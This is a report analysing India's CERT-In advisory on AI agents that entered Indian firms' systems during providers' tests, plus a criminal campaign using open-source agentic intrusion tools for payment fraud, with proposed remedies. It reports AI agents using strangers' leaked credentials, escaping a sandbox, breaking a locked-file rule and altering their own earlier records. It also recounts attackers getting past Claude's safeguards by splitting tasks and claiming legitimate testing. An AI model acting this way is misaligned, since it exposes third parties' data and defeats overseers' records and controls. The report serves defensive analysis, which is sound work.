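| Model providers | There was more than one | Their names, the models involved and where the agents operated from |
| Organisations | They were Indian | Their names, number and sectors |
| Cases | "Multiple" disclosures | The number of intrusions and of agents |
| Dates | The disclosures arrived "recently" | When the agents got in, when the providers noticed and when they told CERT-In |
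| Data | Business records, including personal data and confidential material | How many records, of what kind and about how many people |
| Copies | Nothing | Whether the providers kept copies and whether they have deleted them |
| Effects on systems | The agents read records | Whether they also changed anything |
| Notice to the organisations | Nothing | Whether anybody told them, and when |
| Notice to the people in the records | Nothing | Whether anybody told them, and when |

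CERT-In may not know all of this. For example, a provider may have left the amount of data out of its report or been unable to determine it. But CERT-In must know which companies wrote to it and when.

The number of disclosures would not show the number of intrusions, because one disclosure could cover several organisations and two providers could have reported access to the same organisation. Without a count, even specialists describe the events differently. A month after the advisory, Goswamy referred to India's "first cyber incident" carried out by an AI agent, in the singular.

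The Hindu also asked whether the agents had accessed Indian citizens' personal information. CERT-In reported that the records included personal data but did not say whose it was. An Indian company's records could be about its staff or its customers, in India or abroad. The kind of data also matters, because a list of office phone numbers is much less sensitive than medical files.

A provider with a complete transcript probably holds a copy of whatever the agent read, even if the agent never saved a file. Deleting the transcript at once would protect the people in the records from further exposure, but it could also destroy the only evidence of who they are. A sensible compromise would be for the provider to restrict access to the transcript, give the victim a list of what the agent read, and delete the data once the victim has checked the list. The public does not know whether any provider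 did this in the Indian cases.

CERT-In said that the providers disclosed every incident, but it did not say that they told the affected organisations. It also did not say whether it told the organisations itself, though it may have done so when it established that none had noticed the access.

### What companies and officials have added since

No model provider is known to have confirmed a role in the Indian cases, and The Hindu found no such statement. The newspaper noted that OpenAI's account of the Australian incident covered only Australian systems. On 24 October, Aryan reported security experts' reactions to the advisory but named no provider or victim. Anthropic said it had found no access to Australian government systems, but no company is known to have made a similar statement about India.

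TechCrunch asked CERT-In for more information, but Bot Mutiny's summary of 17 October mentions no reply. No fuller account of the cases is known to have appeared since. The Hindu called on the IT ministry to open an inquiry, collect the details and draw up policies to protect the country's systems. The ministry is not known to have announced an inquiry.

The latest known ministerial reply to parliament on AI and cybersecurity came 11 weeks before the October advisory and does not help answer the questions the advisory raised. According to *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026), published by the Indian news agency ANI on 30 July, the junior IT minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that AI could increase cyber risks through means including automated reconnaissance and credential compromise. The government also cited exercises CERT-In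 had run for 1,470 participants from 345 organisations.

### Whether CERT-In should publish the names

The Hindu's analysis, *India's cyber systems are facing a reckoning driven by AI agents*, argued that CERT-In must publish details of every reported intrusion and name the companies and AI developers responsible. Its main concern was that the providers might have reported privately to a single government agency, as OpenAI did in Australia. The public and even the victims might then be unable to find out whether agents had entered their systems.

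Australia has been much more open. *When AI agents go rogue* (Seth, 2026), published two days before CERT-In's advisory, could already identify whose agent had entered the Medicare portal and when, because Prime Minister Albanese had made this public. However, Albanese was talking about his own government's website, while CERT-In may be dealing with private businesses that have their own customers and legal risks. The Australian example therefore supports naming the provider more than naming the victims.

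#### The victims

There is a strong case for keeping victims' names confidential at first. An exposed key may keep working for months after its owner is warned, as more than half of those in Demir and colleagues' study did. If CERT-In named a company that still had such a key in its public code, criminals would know where to look, and they can act quickly. In the criminal campaign, attackers returned within days to victims that had repaired only part of the damage.

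This argument gets weaker once a victim has replaced the key and narrowed the cloud role, because its name is then much less useful to an intruder. The company's possible embarrassment is a poor reason to keep customers from learning that a stranger has read their data. However, other organisations might hesitate to report their own breaches if they expected CERT-In to publicise them.

Publishing the names would also be a clumsy way to inform victims. A private message could reach them sooner and tell them which key to replace. If someone sent one, it would address The Hindu's concern about the organisations without alerting criminals.

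#### The providers

Security is a weaker reason for keeping the providers' names secret. Knowing which company's agent used a key does not help a criminal find the key. Anthropic showed in July that a provider can admit its role and describe what happened without identifying the organisations affected.

The better argument for confidentiality is that the disclosures were voluntary, so a provider that expects a public row or a lawsuit may review fewer transcripts, or decide that more cases fall below its threshold for reporting. According to Bot Mutiny, a non-profit organisation has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

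The evidence on whether publicity discourages reporting is mixed. OpenAI disclosed another Australian incident after Albanese had named the company, so being named did not stop it from reporting. But by then it was about to face a parliamentary committee, and a company that nobody suspects might behave differently. A newspaper's questions brought out an incident that Google had kept to itself for months. Ravindran and Joshi (2026) recall in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* that they had urged compulsory reporting a month earlier. Compulsory reporting would also give CERT-In less reason to protect providers in return for their cooperation.

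If the providers were named, other governments could ask the same companies about their own systems, and customers could ask what the companies had changed. Naming them would also lift suspicion from companies that had nothing to do with the Indian cases. But a name alone would do little to help an organisation find out whether it was a victim, because access logs record network addresses, not the names of AI companies. The providers would also need to publish the addresses their agents used and the dates of the tests, so that organisations could search any logs they still had.

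A short delay in naming the AI companies could be reasonable if CERT-In had promised it in return for information. Never naming them would be much harder to defend, because it would spare them scrutiny and do little to protect the victims.

#### The other omissions

Neither argument for confidentiality explains most of the remaining gaps. CERT-In could publish the number of cases, the months in which they happened and the approximate amount of data without naming anyone. A description that few organisations fit, such as "a stock exchange, in June", might identify the victim, but a broad category such as finance or healthcare usually would not.

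CERT-In could also say, without making any system easier to attack, whether the providers have deleted their copies of the data and whether anyone has told the organisations and the people in the records about the access. If it doesn't know, it could say so.

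## The criminal campaign using open-source AI agents

The other half of CERT-In's October advisory concerns criminals who deliberately attacked Indian targets for money, running AI agents with software that anyone can download. Most of what is known about their methods comes from later warnings about thefts from Indian financial firms. Those warnings probably concern the same campaign.

### What the tools automate

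Companies often pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, which is called penetration testing. Each traditional tool does one job, such as listing the services a company exposes to the internet, and the specialist reads the results and decides what to try next. With an open-source agentic tool, a person names the target and the goal, and an AI model makes many of those decisions, including which of the older tools to run and when.

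Honest testers have good reasons to want this software. Much of their work is repetitive, and a small company that can't afford a team of specialists may be able to afford a tool. But the software usually can't check whether the target's owner has agreed to the test, and it performs the same actions either way. Criminals can therefore use a testing tool against somebody else's system without modifying it.

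Anyone can also copy open-source code, remove a warning or a safety check, and publish the result under a new name. Defenders who search for the original name may miss the copy, and one tool with five names can look like five tools. CERT-In took the many deployments it found as a sign that ready-made intrusion tools were widely available. That seems right, but some deployments may belong to students or legitimate testers, so the number of deployments is a poor guide to the number of criminals.

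The developer of ARTEX, one of the tools used in the Indian attacks, restricted access to it in October after researchers linked it to attacks on South Korean banks, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. Such restrictions may not help much once criminals have adopted a tool, because anyone who already has a working copy can presumably keep using it.

These tools also need an AI model to make the decisions. If criminals rent one from a model provider, the provider may notice and close the account. If they download a model and run it on their own computers, no outside company has a transcript to review, so the internal reviews that uncovered the test cases could not uncover such an attack.

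### The campaign called Crafty Falcon

On 4 November CERT-In updated its 9 October warning about thefts through payment interfaces and named the campaign Crafty Falcon. Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud* (2026) lists four tools the agency had identified: ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. CERT-In said the tools could carry out a whole attack on their own, writing new scripts and adjusting them to the target's responses.

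CERT-In is not known to have explicitly identified Crafty Falcon as the campaign in CIAD-2026-0049. The descriptions match closely. Both mention financial motives, public AI tools and repeat attacks on victims that had made incomplete repairs. However, in an advisory of 20 November, CERT-In listed the exploitation of payment systems and the misuse of open-source agentic tools as separate subjects of its recent warnings, so there could be two overlapping campaigns. The figures on speed come from the October advisory, and the account of how money was stolen comes from the warnings about financial firms.

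The targets included digital lenders, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and non-banking financial companies, which make loans without a full banking licence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In: AI Cyber Gang Targets Banks, Fintech Firms* (2026). Many such firms have software that pays out money automatically, so an intruder who controls it can send money without deceiving an employee.

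Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* quotes an advisory in which the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a government body, describes the steps of an attack. The criminals get in through unpatched software or a badly configured server, sometimes one that handles customers' complaints. They look for the systems that pay out funds, then send money to mule accounts at several banks, where others can quickly withdraw or transfer it. Finally, they delete records to obstruct the investigation. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) adds that attackers tested compromised systems with small payments before attempting larger ones.

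I4C found unauthorised transfers of several crore rupees (a crore is ten million) in individual cases. *Black October Gets Worse* (Pereira, 2026) says smaller Indian lenders reportedly lost ₹300 crore (three billion rupees) over two months. That figure is second-hand and covers cyberattacks in general, so it can't be used as a total for this campaign. InternetUA noted that CERT-In did not publish losses or victims' names. IANS mentions October attacks on State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and the lender Spandana Sphoorty, but does not attribute them to Crafty Falcon.

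By 20 November, either the problem had spread beyond finance or CERT-In had begun to see more of it. The agency reported unauthorised payments at companies that support government-linked payment systems and at platforms that pay vendors. The attackers altered the business records behind a payment, which then went through the normal approval process. If someone changes a supplier's bank details, for example, every later check may confirm a payment to the wrong account.

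CERT-In described these payment frauds separately from its findings on agentic tools, which it had seen used in attacks on businesses, government bodies, universities and research institutes. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) directly connects AI-assisted attacks with the abuse of business workflows. Agents may well have helped with some of the frauds, but a person with a stolen login can also change a supplier's bank details without one.

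### From days to a few hours

CERT-In reported in October that the time between initial access (when the intruder first gets in) and final impact (the harm the intruder came to do, such as moving money) had fallen from days to a few hours. It did not publish how many attacks it had timed or which earlier attacks it was comparing them with. The claim is plausible, and Google's September report of rapid credential theft by agents lends it some support.

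An agent saves time mainly between steps. A human intruder has to read scan results, interpret them, write or find a script, and stop to sleep, while an agent can go from one result to the next command in seconds. Several agents can also divide the work. If six systems each take 40 minutes to examine, one agent needs four hours and six agents need 40 minutes. The gain is smaller when one step depends on another, because no agent can use a password until one of them has found it.

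CERT-In also said that groups of agents worked in parallel for "hours to days". This can be consistent with the shorter time to final impact. Agents may spend a long time searching for a way in before that time is counted, and the operation may continue against other victims after the first theft.

The timeline below shows how the change would affect a hypothetical lender whose security analyst reviews alerts once a day, at 9 a.m. In both versions, an intruder gets in at 6 p.m. on Monday and sets off one alert.

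| Time | Attack that takes three days | Attack that takes four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The analyst reviews the alerts and finds nothing wrong | The analyst reviews the alerts and finds nothing wrong |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | The intruder gets in and sets off an alert | The agents get in and set off an alert |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | The intruder is still studying the first system | The agents reach the payment system and send a small test payment |
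| Monday, 10 p.m. | The intruder stops for the night | The agents send the money to mule accounts |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The analyst sees the alert and shuts the intruder out | The analyst sees the alert 11 hours after the money has gone |
| Thursday, 6 p.m. | The theft would have happened now | The lender is still trying to recover its money |

In both versions, the analyst does the same work and sees the alert after 15 hours. A daily review was adequate against the slower attack but nearly useless against the faster one. If four-hour attacks begin at random times, only one in six will still be under way when the analyst starts the review at 9 a.m. If the analyst works only on weekdays, the proportion drops to about one in eight.

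In November, four days before Diwali, CERT-In warned that attackers had timed attacks to coincide with weekends, holidays and other periods of reduced monitoring. At the invented lender, nobody looks at the alerts between 9 a.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. That gives an intruder 72 hours, which might be enough even for a slow human team. Criminals have long attacked at weekends, but with agents they don't have to work through the weekend themselves.

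The example also optimistically assumes that the intrusion raises an alert and that the analyst recognises it. If the analyst then needs an hour to act, someone would have to check the alerts at least every three hours, day and night, to stop a four-hour attack reliably. A small lender is unlikely to have the staff for this, so it would need software that can hold a suspicious payment or suspend an account before anyone looks at the alert.

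### Why victims were attacked again

In October, the only repeat attacks CERT-In described were on victims with incomplete repairs, who were attacked again within days and at greater scale. In its November update, it reported continued successful attacks on firms that had already received its restricted warnings and carried out repairs. The agency said that attackers had deliberately returned to some organisations, including ones that had not fully fixed the weaknesses found earlier. The word "including" leaves open the possibility that some firms had fixed them and the attackers found another way in.

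A repair can easily be incomplete. Suppose the invented lender disables the account that the agents used on Monday night. During those four hours the agents may also have created a second account, copied a key to the payment system or found a forgotten test server, any of which could still give the criminals access. If the criminals kept the agents' notes, they can start the second attack at the payment system without repeating the exploratory work. This would explain the greater scale, although CERT-In did not give a reason for it.

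The deletion of records that I4C described makes the problem worse, because the victim may fix only the weakness it knows about before restarting its systems. Financial firms are also under pressure to restart quickly, because a lender that cannot make payments loses customers as well as money.

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, told financial firms in a 19 October advisory that after a credential is exposed or an intrusion is confirmed, they should treat their systems as compromised until a forensic review clears them. EconoTimes' *RBI Advisory Calls for Forensic Clearance After Credential Exposure, Report Says* (2026) attributes this to The Economic Times, which had reviewed the document. The rule is sound because a firm that assumes an intruder has gone unless someone finds a trace is relying on records the intruder may have deleted. But a forensic review can take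 much longer than the few days attackers needed to return, so the firm also has to keep the affected systems isolated until the review is finished.

### Chinese-made tools and the question of who used them

Much of the foreign coverage stressed the tools' origin. *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* (Poireault, 2026) called them Chinese-made, and CNA put the link to China in its headline, *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026). InternetUA's more exact summary reports that researchers connect at least two of the four tools with China and that CERT-In has not alleged that any state coordinated the attacks.

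The origin of a public tool such as CyberStrikeAI is weak evidence about its user. In February 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team described a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker who used AI services to get into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet threats, later found CyberStrikeAI on a server connected with that campaign and traced the tool to a developer in China. The attacker relied on exposed management pages and weak passwords, much as CERT-In found in India.

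According to InternetUA, the security company CrowdStrike found ARTEX in attacks on South Korean banks from late September and in a spying campaign by a China-linked group against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The South Korean attacks resemble the Indian ones more closely than the spying campaign does, but a shared tool does not establish that the same criminals were responsible.

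### Evidence from other countries

The best-known earlier case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic believed that the group behind it, which it called GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers had divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing.

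Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts because the attackers were using its service. In the Indian campaign, people also chose the target and agents did most of the work, but the attackers used public tools and acted for profit.

The Indian defence think tank CAPSS (2026) lists GTG-1002 among notable attacks that used AI agents. It cites research by the US Congressional Research Service, which found that agents reduce the work for sophisticated states and could extend the abilities of groups with fewer resources. The second effect seems more relevant to India because agents could give small criminal groups abilities they could not otherwise afford, while states can already hire skilled hackers.

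According to InternetUA, an attacker recently used Cairn with DeepSeek's models and Claude Code to break into the websites of more than 100 companies in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and spent about $5,000, or less than $50 per company.

Official warnings from late 2026 suggest that such attacks have become common. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

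This agrees with CERT-In's finding that the underlying weaknesses were conventional. Defenders therefore do not need to invent protection against an unknown kind of attack, but they may still respond too slowly. The invented lender's daily review failed to stop a familiar kind of theft because the theft took only four hours. Persistence also matters, because an attacker who can try again with almost no effort or expense will eventually find a system where someone forgot to install an update.

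Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate. Pereira writes that Japan launched an emergency response. Many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access. There may also have been fewer separate attacks than reports, because a breach at one supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

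On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The timing fits the British and Japanese evidence, and India's first warning about payment thefts also dates from October. None of this shows that a single group was behind the attacks, since they could have increased in many places at once because cheaper models and better public tools became available to criminals everywhere at about the same time.

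### The report of self-spreading AI malware

A week after the October advisory, The New Indian Express published an opinion article by Ravindran and Joshi whose summary line referred to "Self-propagating AI malware spotted recently in India and abroad". Self-propagating malware, or a worm, copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing each step. An AI worm would be much harder to contain than the attacks described so far, because it could keep spreading after its makers had abandoned it or been imprisoned.

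The article does not support the claim about India. Ravindran and Joshi write that specialists at an AI laboratory showed, in a controlled setting, that models could carry out key steps in spreading working AI systems between devices. Their Indian examples are the two categories in CERT-In's advisory, test agents and criminals' agents, and CERT-In did not describe either as copying itself to new machines. They also mention a group of agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to collect data from a Chinese mapping service, but those agents were reportedly part of a test and did not spread either.

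The summary line may have mixed up the laboratory's "AI worms" with the Indian incidents. CERT-In's observation that agents repeatedly used the same exposed credential could add to the confusion, although reusing a credential is different from spreading to new computers. The repeat attacks on financial firms don't require a worm either, because the criminals could have run their tools again.

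## What CERT-In told organisations and AI developers to do

In the October advisory, CERT-In gave separate advice to organisations with systems to protect and to the companies and research teams that test AI agents. Most of the advice to organisations covers ordinary security work. The advice to developers is more unusual because it covers how to keep agents out of other people's systems during tests.

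### Measures for organisations

Kanchwala, who credits most of the list to the technology site Digit, reports five measures.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Scan code repositories and configuration files for exposed credentials | The organisation doesn't know that outsiders can read its keys | Leaks where nobody scans, such as a former employee's personal account |
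| Replace compromised keys | A leaked key still works after someone deletes it from a file | A leak of the replacement key |
| Remove unused applications | Forgotten software still connects to real data | Intrusion through software still in use |
| Limit cloud access to what is necessary | One leaked key opens far more than its program uses | Access to the data the program does use |
| After confirmed unauthorised access, treat systems as compromised until forensic checks clear them | An intruder keeps a second way in after an incomplete repair | Access that nobody has discovered |

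The measures depend on one another. Suppose the invented bus company limits its database key to the table of passenger numbers but leaves the key in public code. An agent could no longer use the key to read the staff records, but it could still read the passenger numbers. If the company scans for exposed keys but doesn't replace them, the keys it finds will still work. A company with time for only one job should replace the keys it already knows are public, because that shuts out everyone who has found them.

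The fifth measure becomes useful to the test agents' victims only once someone tells them about the access. Even if a test agent read only a dozen rows, a company has reason to treat its systems as compromised, because a criminal may have found the same key earlier and the provider's transcript covers only the provider's own agent. The company could reasonably match its investigation to the key's permissions. A key that opens one table calls for a much smaller investigation than one that controls the whole cloud account.

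### Measures for AI developers

CERT-In asked developers to keep test environments separate from live systems and to restrict network access. It also asked them to use fake credentials in tests, block the reuse of other people's credentials, give each agent run its own short-lived identity, and keep tamper-resistant logs. If an agent still gets into someone's system, CERT-In says the developer should promptly notify it and the affected organisation.

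Fake credentials limit the harm if an agent misuses or publishes a key that the tester gave it. They don't help when the agent finds a real key in public code, as happened in India. The block on other people's credentials addresses that behaviour, but it is hard to build because the software has to recognise a credential, which may be an ordinary word or a disguised string, and work out whether the tester supplied it. A written rule is much easier to add and often works, but Kimi K3 broke a similar rule about locked files in 13 of 100 sessions, so developers would do well to use both the block and the rule.

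If each run has its own identity, a developer can see which run did what and stop one without stopping the others. If that identity expires soon, so does the agent's access to whatever the tester had opened for it. Tamper-resistant logs would make it harder for an agent to modify its earlier records, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the British test. Both measures make it easier to establish afterwards where an agent went, but neither keeps it out of someone else's system.

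Direct notice to the owner is valuable because telling CERT-In alone would leave an exposed key in use until the agency passed the message on. But "promptly" is vague about how soon developers should give notice. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian government what it suspected. A short first message naming the exposed key would let the owner replace it while the developer finished investigating.

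### Default-deny networking

The strict way to restrict an agent's network access is default-deny networking, in which the tester allows only the addresses the task requires and the network blocks every other outside connection. Many networks instead block only addresses known to be dangerous. That would not protect the bus company, because its address would not be on the list.

Default-deny networking controls which addresses an agent can reach but has little effect on what it does there. Suppose the tester allows only the six bus companies' public websites and one code-hosting site. The agent can still read the sixth company's repository and find the database key. If the database has its own address, the agent's attempt to connect to it fails. If the agent can reach the database through the company's public website, the connection succeeds because the tester has allowed that address.

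The known incidents differ in how much the setting would have helped.

| Incident | Network arrangement | Probable effect of default-deny networking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three July disclosures | A connection left open by mistake | It would have stopped all three, provided someone checked that it worked, because fictional targets don't require the internet |
| Hugging Face, July | A sandbox that the agents got out of | Uncertain, because the agents had already defeated one barrier |
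| British test | Internet access given on purpose | It would depend on the sites allowed |
| Australian Medicare portal | Apparently open, for research on public spending | Perhaps none, because the task called for government websites |
| Indian cases | Activity "on the internet" | It would have blocked logins to any system not on the list |

Confining an agent to a list of pages does little harm to many tests. An agent solving a programming problem can work from files and documentation that the tester downloads in advance. The restriction does much more harm when the test measures how well the agent uses the internet. A good researcher finds sources that nobody suggested, and an agent confined to a list can't show whether it would. The list may also give away part of the answer, or leave out a page the agent needs, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to its ability.

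A permanent ban on realistic tests could also reduce safety. Intrusions that would have happened during testing could instead happen after the agent is released, when the developer may keep fewer records.

Developers have several compromises available, each with its own weakness:

- A saved copy of part of the web lets an agent search without touching anyone's system. The tester can even plant an invented company's key in it and see whether the agent uses it. But the pages go out of date, and the copy can't fully reproduce how real websites respond.
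- Read-only access lets the agent view pages but not send or publish anything. It would have stopped the invented tip to the Philadelphia police and the malicious package on PyPI. It might not stop an agent from reading private records with a working key, which is what happened in India.
- A person can approve each new site. This is practical for a few runs but not for a large programme. If someone had spent 30 seconds approving a single site in each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the work would have taken about 1,175 hours.

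The most sensible arrangement is probably to block connections by default and allow open access only for a small number of runs, which a tester has to justify and watch as they happen. That would preserve some realistic testing and greatly reduce the number of runs in which a rare mistake could affect someone outside the test.

### CERT-In's guidance from April to November

The October advisory was CERT-In's third major document of the year on AI and cyberattacks. The first, CIAD-2026-0020 of 26 April, was about the hacking abilities of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. CERT-In told organisations to strengthen monitoring, expose fewer systems, divide up their networks and give access only where necessary, according to Tech2's *Government issues advisory against AI-driven cyber attacks for MSMEs [micro, small and medium enterprises], organisations and individuals*.

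On 25 May CERT-In followed with its Blueprint, a more detailed 38-page document. CERT-In argued that organisations can no longer rely only on periodic assessments and should put more emphasis on continuous monitoring, fast repairs and tight control of who can use what. The best-known part is a 12-hour target for patching (installing a supplier's fix for a software flaw). The Hacker News (2026) reported that if no patch exists yet, CERT-In advises temporary measures such as isolating the system, restricting access to it or turning off the affected feature.

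Faster patching would not have prevented the test cases as CERT-In described them, because a patch cannot fix a password that a company has published. It could help more against the criminals, who sometimes got in through unpatched software. Even so, 12 hours is long compared with the few hours that attackers in one campaign needed to get from first entry to final impact.

Other parts of the Blueprint fit the test cases better. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) reports that CERT-In made "Zero Trust" a core principle, meaning that a system keeps checking users and programs after they log in and doesn't trust them just because they are inside the network. The Blueprint recommends monitoring sessions and setting conditions on access. For example, a key might work only from the company's own servers.

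The Blueprint also recommends a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a program, and an equivalent list for AI systems. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company with such a list can quickly find which of its programs use that component, though the list would not reveal a leaked key.

By 6 November CERT-In had added its guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. These audits are most useful to organisations that run their own AI systems. The victims of the test agents may not have used AI at all, so auditing only AI systems could have missed the exposed keys.

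| Date (2026) | Document | For whom | Main request | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | Advisory CIAD-2026-0020 | Organisations, small firms and individuals | Better monitoring, fewer exposed systems and narrower access | No |
| 25 May | Blueprint | Organisations | Patching within 12 hours, continuous monitoring and tighter control of access | Apparently not; CERT-In presents it as guidance |
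| 15 October | Advisory CIAD-2026-0049 | Organisations and AI developers | Replacing exposed keys; keeping tests away from live systems | No |
| By 6 November | Guidelines on auditing AI security | Auditors and organisations with AI systems | Security audits of AI systems | Issued as guidelines, not as a direction |

The 12-hour patching target in CERT-In's Blueprint seems to be a recommendation, although The Hacker News used "mandates" in its headline. CERT-In used "should" for the Blueprint's priorities, and its website lists the document separately from its binding directions. CERT-In can issue guidelines as well as directions, according to the law firm JSA (2026). An industry regulator or a large customer could still make the target compulsory for the firms it deals with.

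The public record does not show whether the victims ignored earlier advice, because CERT-In has not said when the agents got in. Some of the access may have happened before the Blueprint appeared, or even before the April advisory.

### Whether small firms can follow the advice

According to Free Press Journal, CERT-In said in April that small businesses were particularly vulnerable because they had limited security infrastructure and resources. It urged them to deploy advanced threat detection, monitor their networks continuously and keep detailed logs. Firms that lack the money for basic security are unlikely to be able to afford round-the-clock monitoring.

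Staffing alone can make the 12-hour target hard to meet. If a firm's only administrator works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and patches come out at random times, the administrator will be at work at some point in the 12 hours after release for only about 60% of patches. A patch released just after 5 p.m. on Friday will wait 64 hours. These figures assume that the administrator hears of the patch at once and can install it without testing, which is risky on a system that takes customer orders.

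A firm that cannot fix a flaw immediately could use the Blueprint's temporary measures until it can. CERT-In suggested them for flaws with no patch, but they work just as well when a firm has no administrator available. A small shop could have its hosting company take a vulnerable admin page offline on Friday night and repair it on Monday. Taking the checkout page offline, however, would mean losing the weekend's sales.

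Another reply is that the measures most relevant to the test cases are among the cheapest. Free tools can scan for leaked keys, and a small firm may have only a few keys to replace. Owners of Indian websites also responded comparatively well to Demir and colleagues' warnings, so many seem able to act on a specific warning even if they would never find the problem themselves.

CERT-In's website also lists a shorter document for micro, small and medium enterprises, *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls*, alongside the Blueprint. It is a more realistic starting point for these firms than the 38-page Blueprint, although a firm without technical staff would still need someone to carry out the controls.

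These replies answer the objection much better for leaked keys than for continuous monitoring. A small firm can replace a key in an afternoon, but it can't monitor its network around the clock. For that it has to depend on the companies that supply its cloud services, website and payment software, which can spread the cost over thousands of customers and choose safer settings for all of them.

### Advice from companies that sell security

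Most of the experts the press quoted on the advisory work for companies that sell security products. Sunil Sharma of Sophos told Business Standard that organisations should treat each AI agent as a separate identity with only the access it needs. He also recommended isolating tests from production systems and rehearsing the response to an incident at 2 a.m. Jaydeep Singh of Kaspersky told the Press Trust of India that organisations should treat agents as part of their attack surface, the points through which an intruder could get in.

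This advice is reasonable for a company that uses its own agents, but it would have done little for the victims of the test agents, which belonged to outsiders. A company can't assign an identity to an agent it doesn't know about, and an intruding agent that logs in with the company's key appears under the identity of the program the key belongs to. Sharma's rehearsal is more useful to the criminals' targets, because the criminals chose times when few staff were watching.

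Atul Arya, the head of Blackstraw, which sells digital transformation services, suggested that agents could act freely on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo. For "anything consequential or irreversible", he said, companies should have a person approve the action first. It is hard to decide which actions fit that description. Reading a record may look harmless to whoever writes the rule because it changes nothing in the database, but if an outsider learns a customer's medical history, that disclosure can't be undone. AI developers who adopt Arya's rule should therefore treat the first login to any outside system as consequential.

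These experts may be right, but they also have a commercial interest, which may help explain why they talked about controlling and monitoring agents when the cheapest remedy for the test cases was to replace some keys.

### What AI developers have changed

OpenAI has announced the clearest changes. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the later pause and the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

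A pause prevents new incidents only while it lasts, so the lasting changes matter more. OpenAI's frontier training now has no live internet access, which keeps an agent in training from reaching outside systems as long as the barrier holds. The company has its strongest models continually test that barrier so that staff can find and fix weaknesses. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This limits the damage once somebody notices a problem, but in the Australian case OpenAI did not discover the access until long after it had ended.

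OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These steps make someone responsible for asking, before the work starts, what could go wrong.

The ban on live internet access would have prevented the incident in May, when an agent in an ordinary training run used a stranger's token to look for a protein file. It is less clear how much the ban would help in cases like the Indian ones. CERT-In described those as research and evaluation, but OpenAI's statement about internet access concerns training. A developer could block internet access during training and still allow it when testing how well the finished model uses the web.

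Anthropic had halted its cyber evaluations in July. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable.

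The delay gives Anthropic's staff time to improve their safeguards, but it doesn't restrict what existing models can reach during a test. Neither Anthropic nor Google is known to have made a commitment on internet access like OpenAI's. Google's Gemini model got into three companies' websites by guessing during a test in May.

OpenAI's September pause came before CERT-In's advisory, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have presented its changes as a response to India. No AI company has publicly said which of CERT-In's recommendations it follows, so organisations in India can't yet tell whether the next round of tests will be run differently.

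## Indian law and the proposals for compulsory disclosure

CERT-In called the AI companies' reports voluntary. India has a compulsory reporting rule with a six-hour deadline, but the six hours begin only when someone notices the incident, and only the AI companies had noticed the access. It is uncertain whether the rule applies to a foreign company whose own agent was the intruder, and no court appears to have decided this. If it doesn't apply, nobody had to report the access until one of the companies chose to disclose it.

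### Six hours from noticing

Section 70B of the Information Technology Act gives CERT-In the power to require reports, according to JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026). Under subsection (6), the agency can demand information from and give directions to service providers, data centres, companies, intermediaries (businesses that store or pass on other people's data) and "any other person". Anyone who fails to comply risks up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ten million rupees, or both. The maximum fine was 100,000 rupees until Parliament raised it in 2023.

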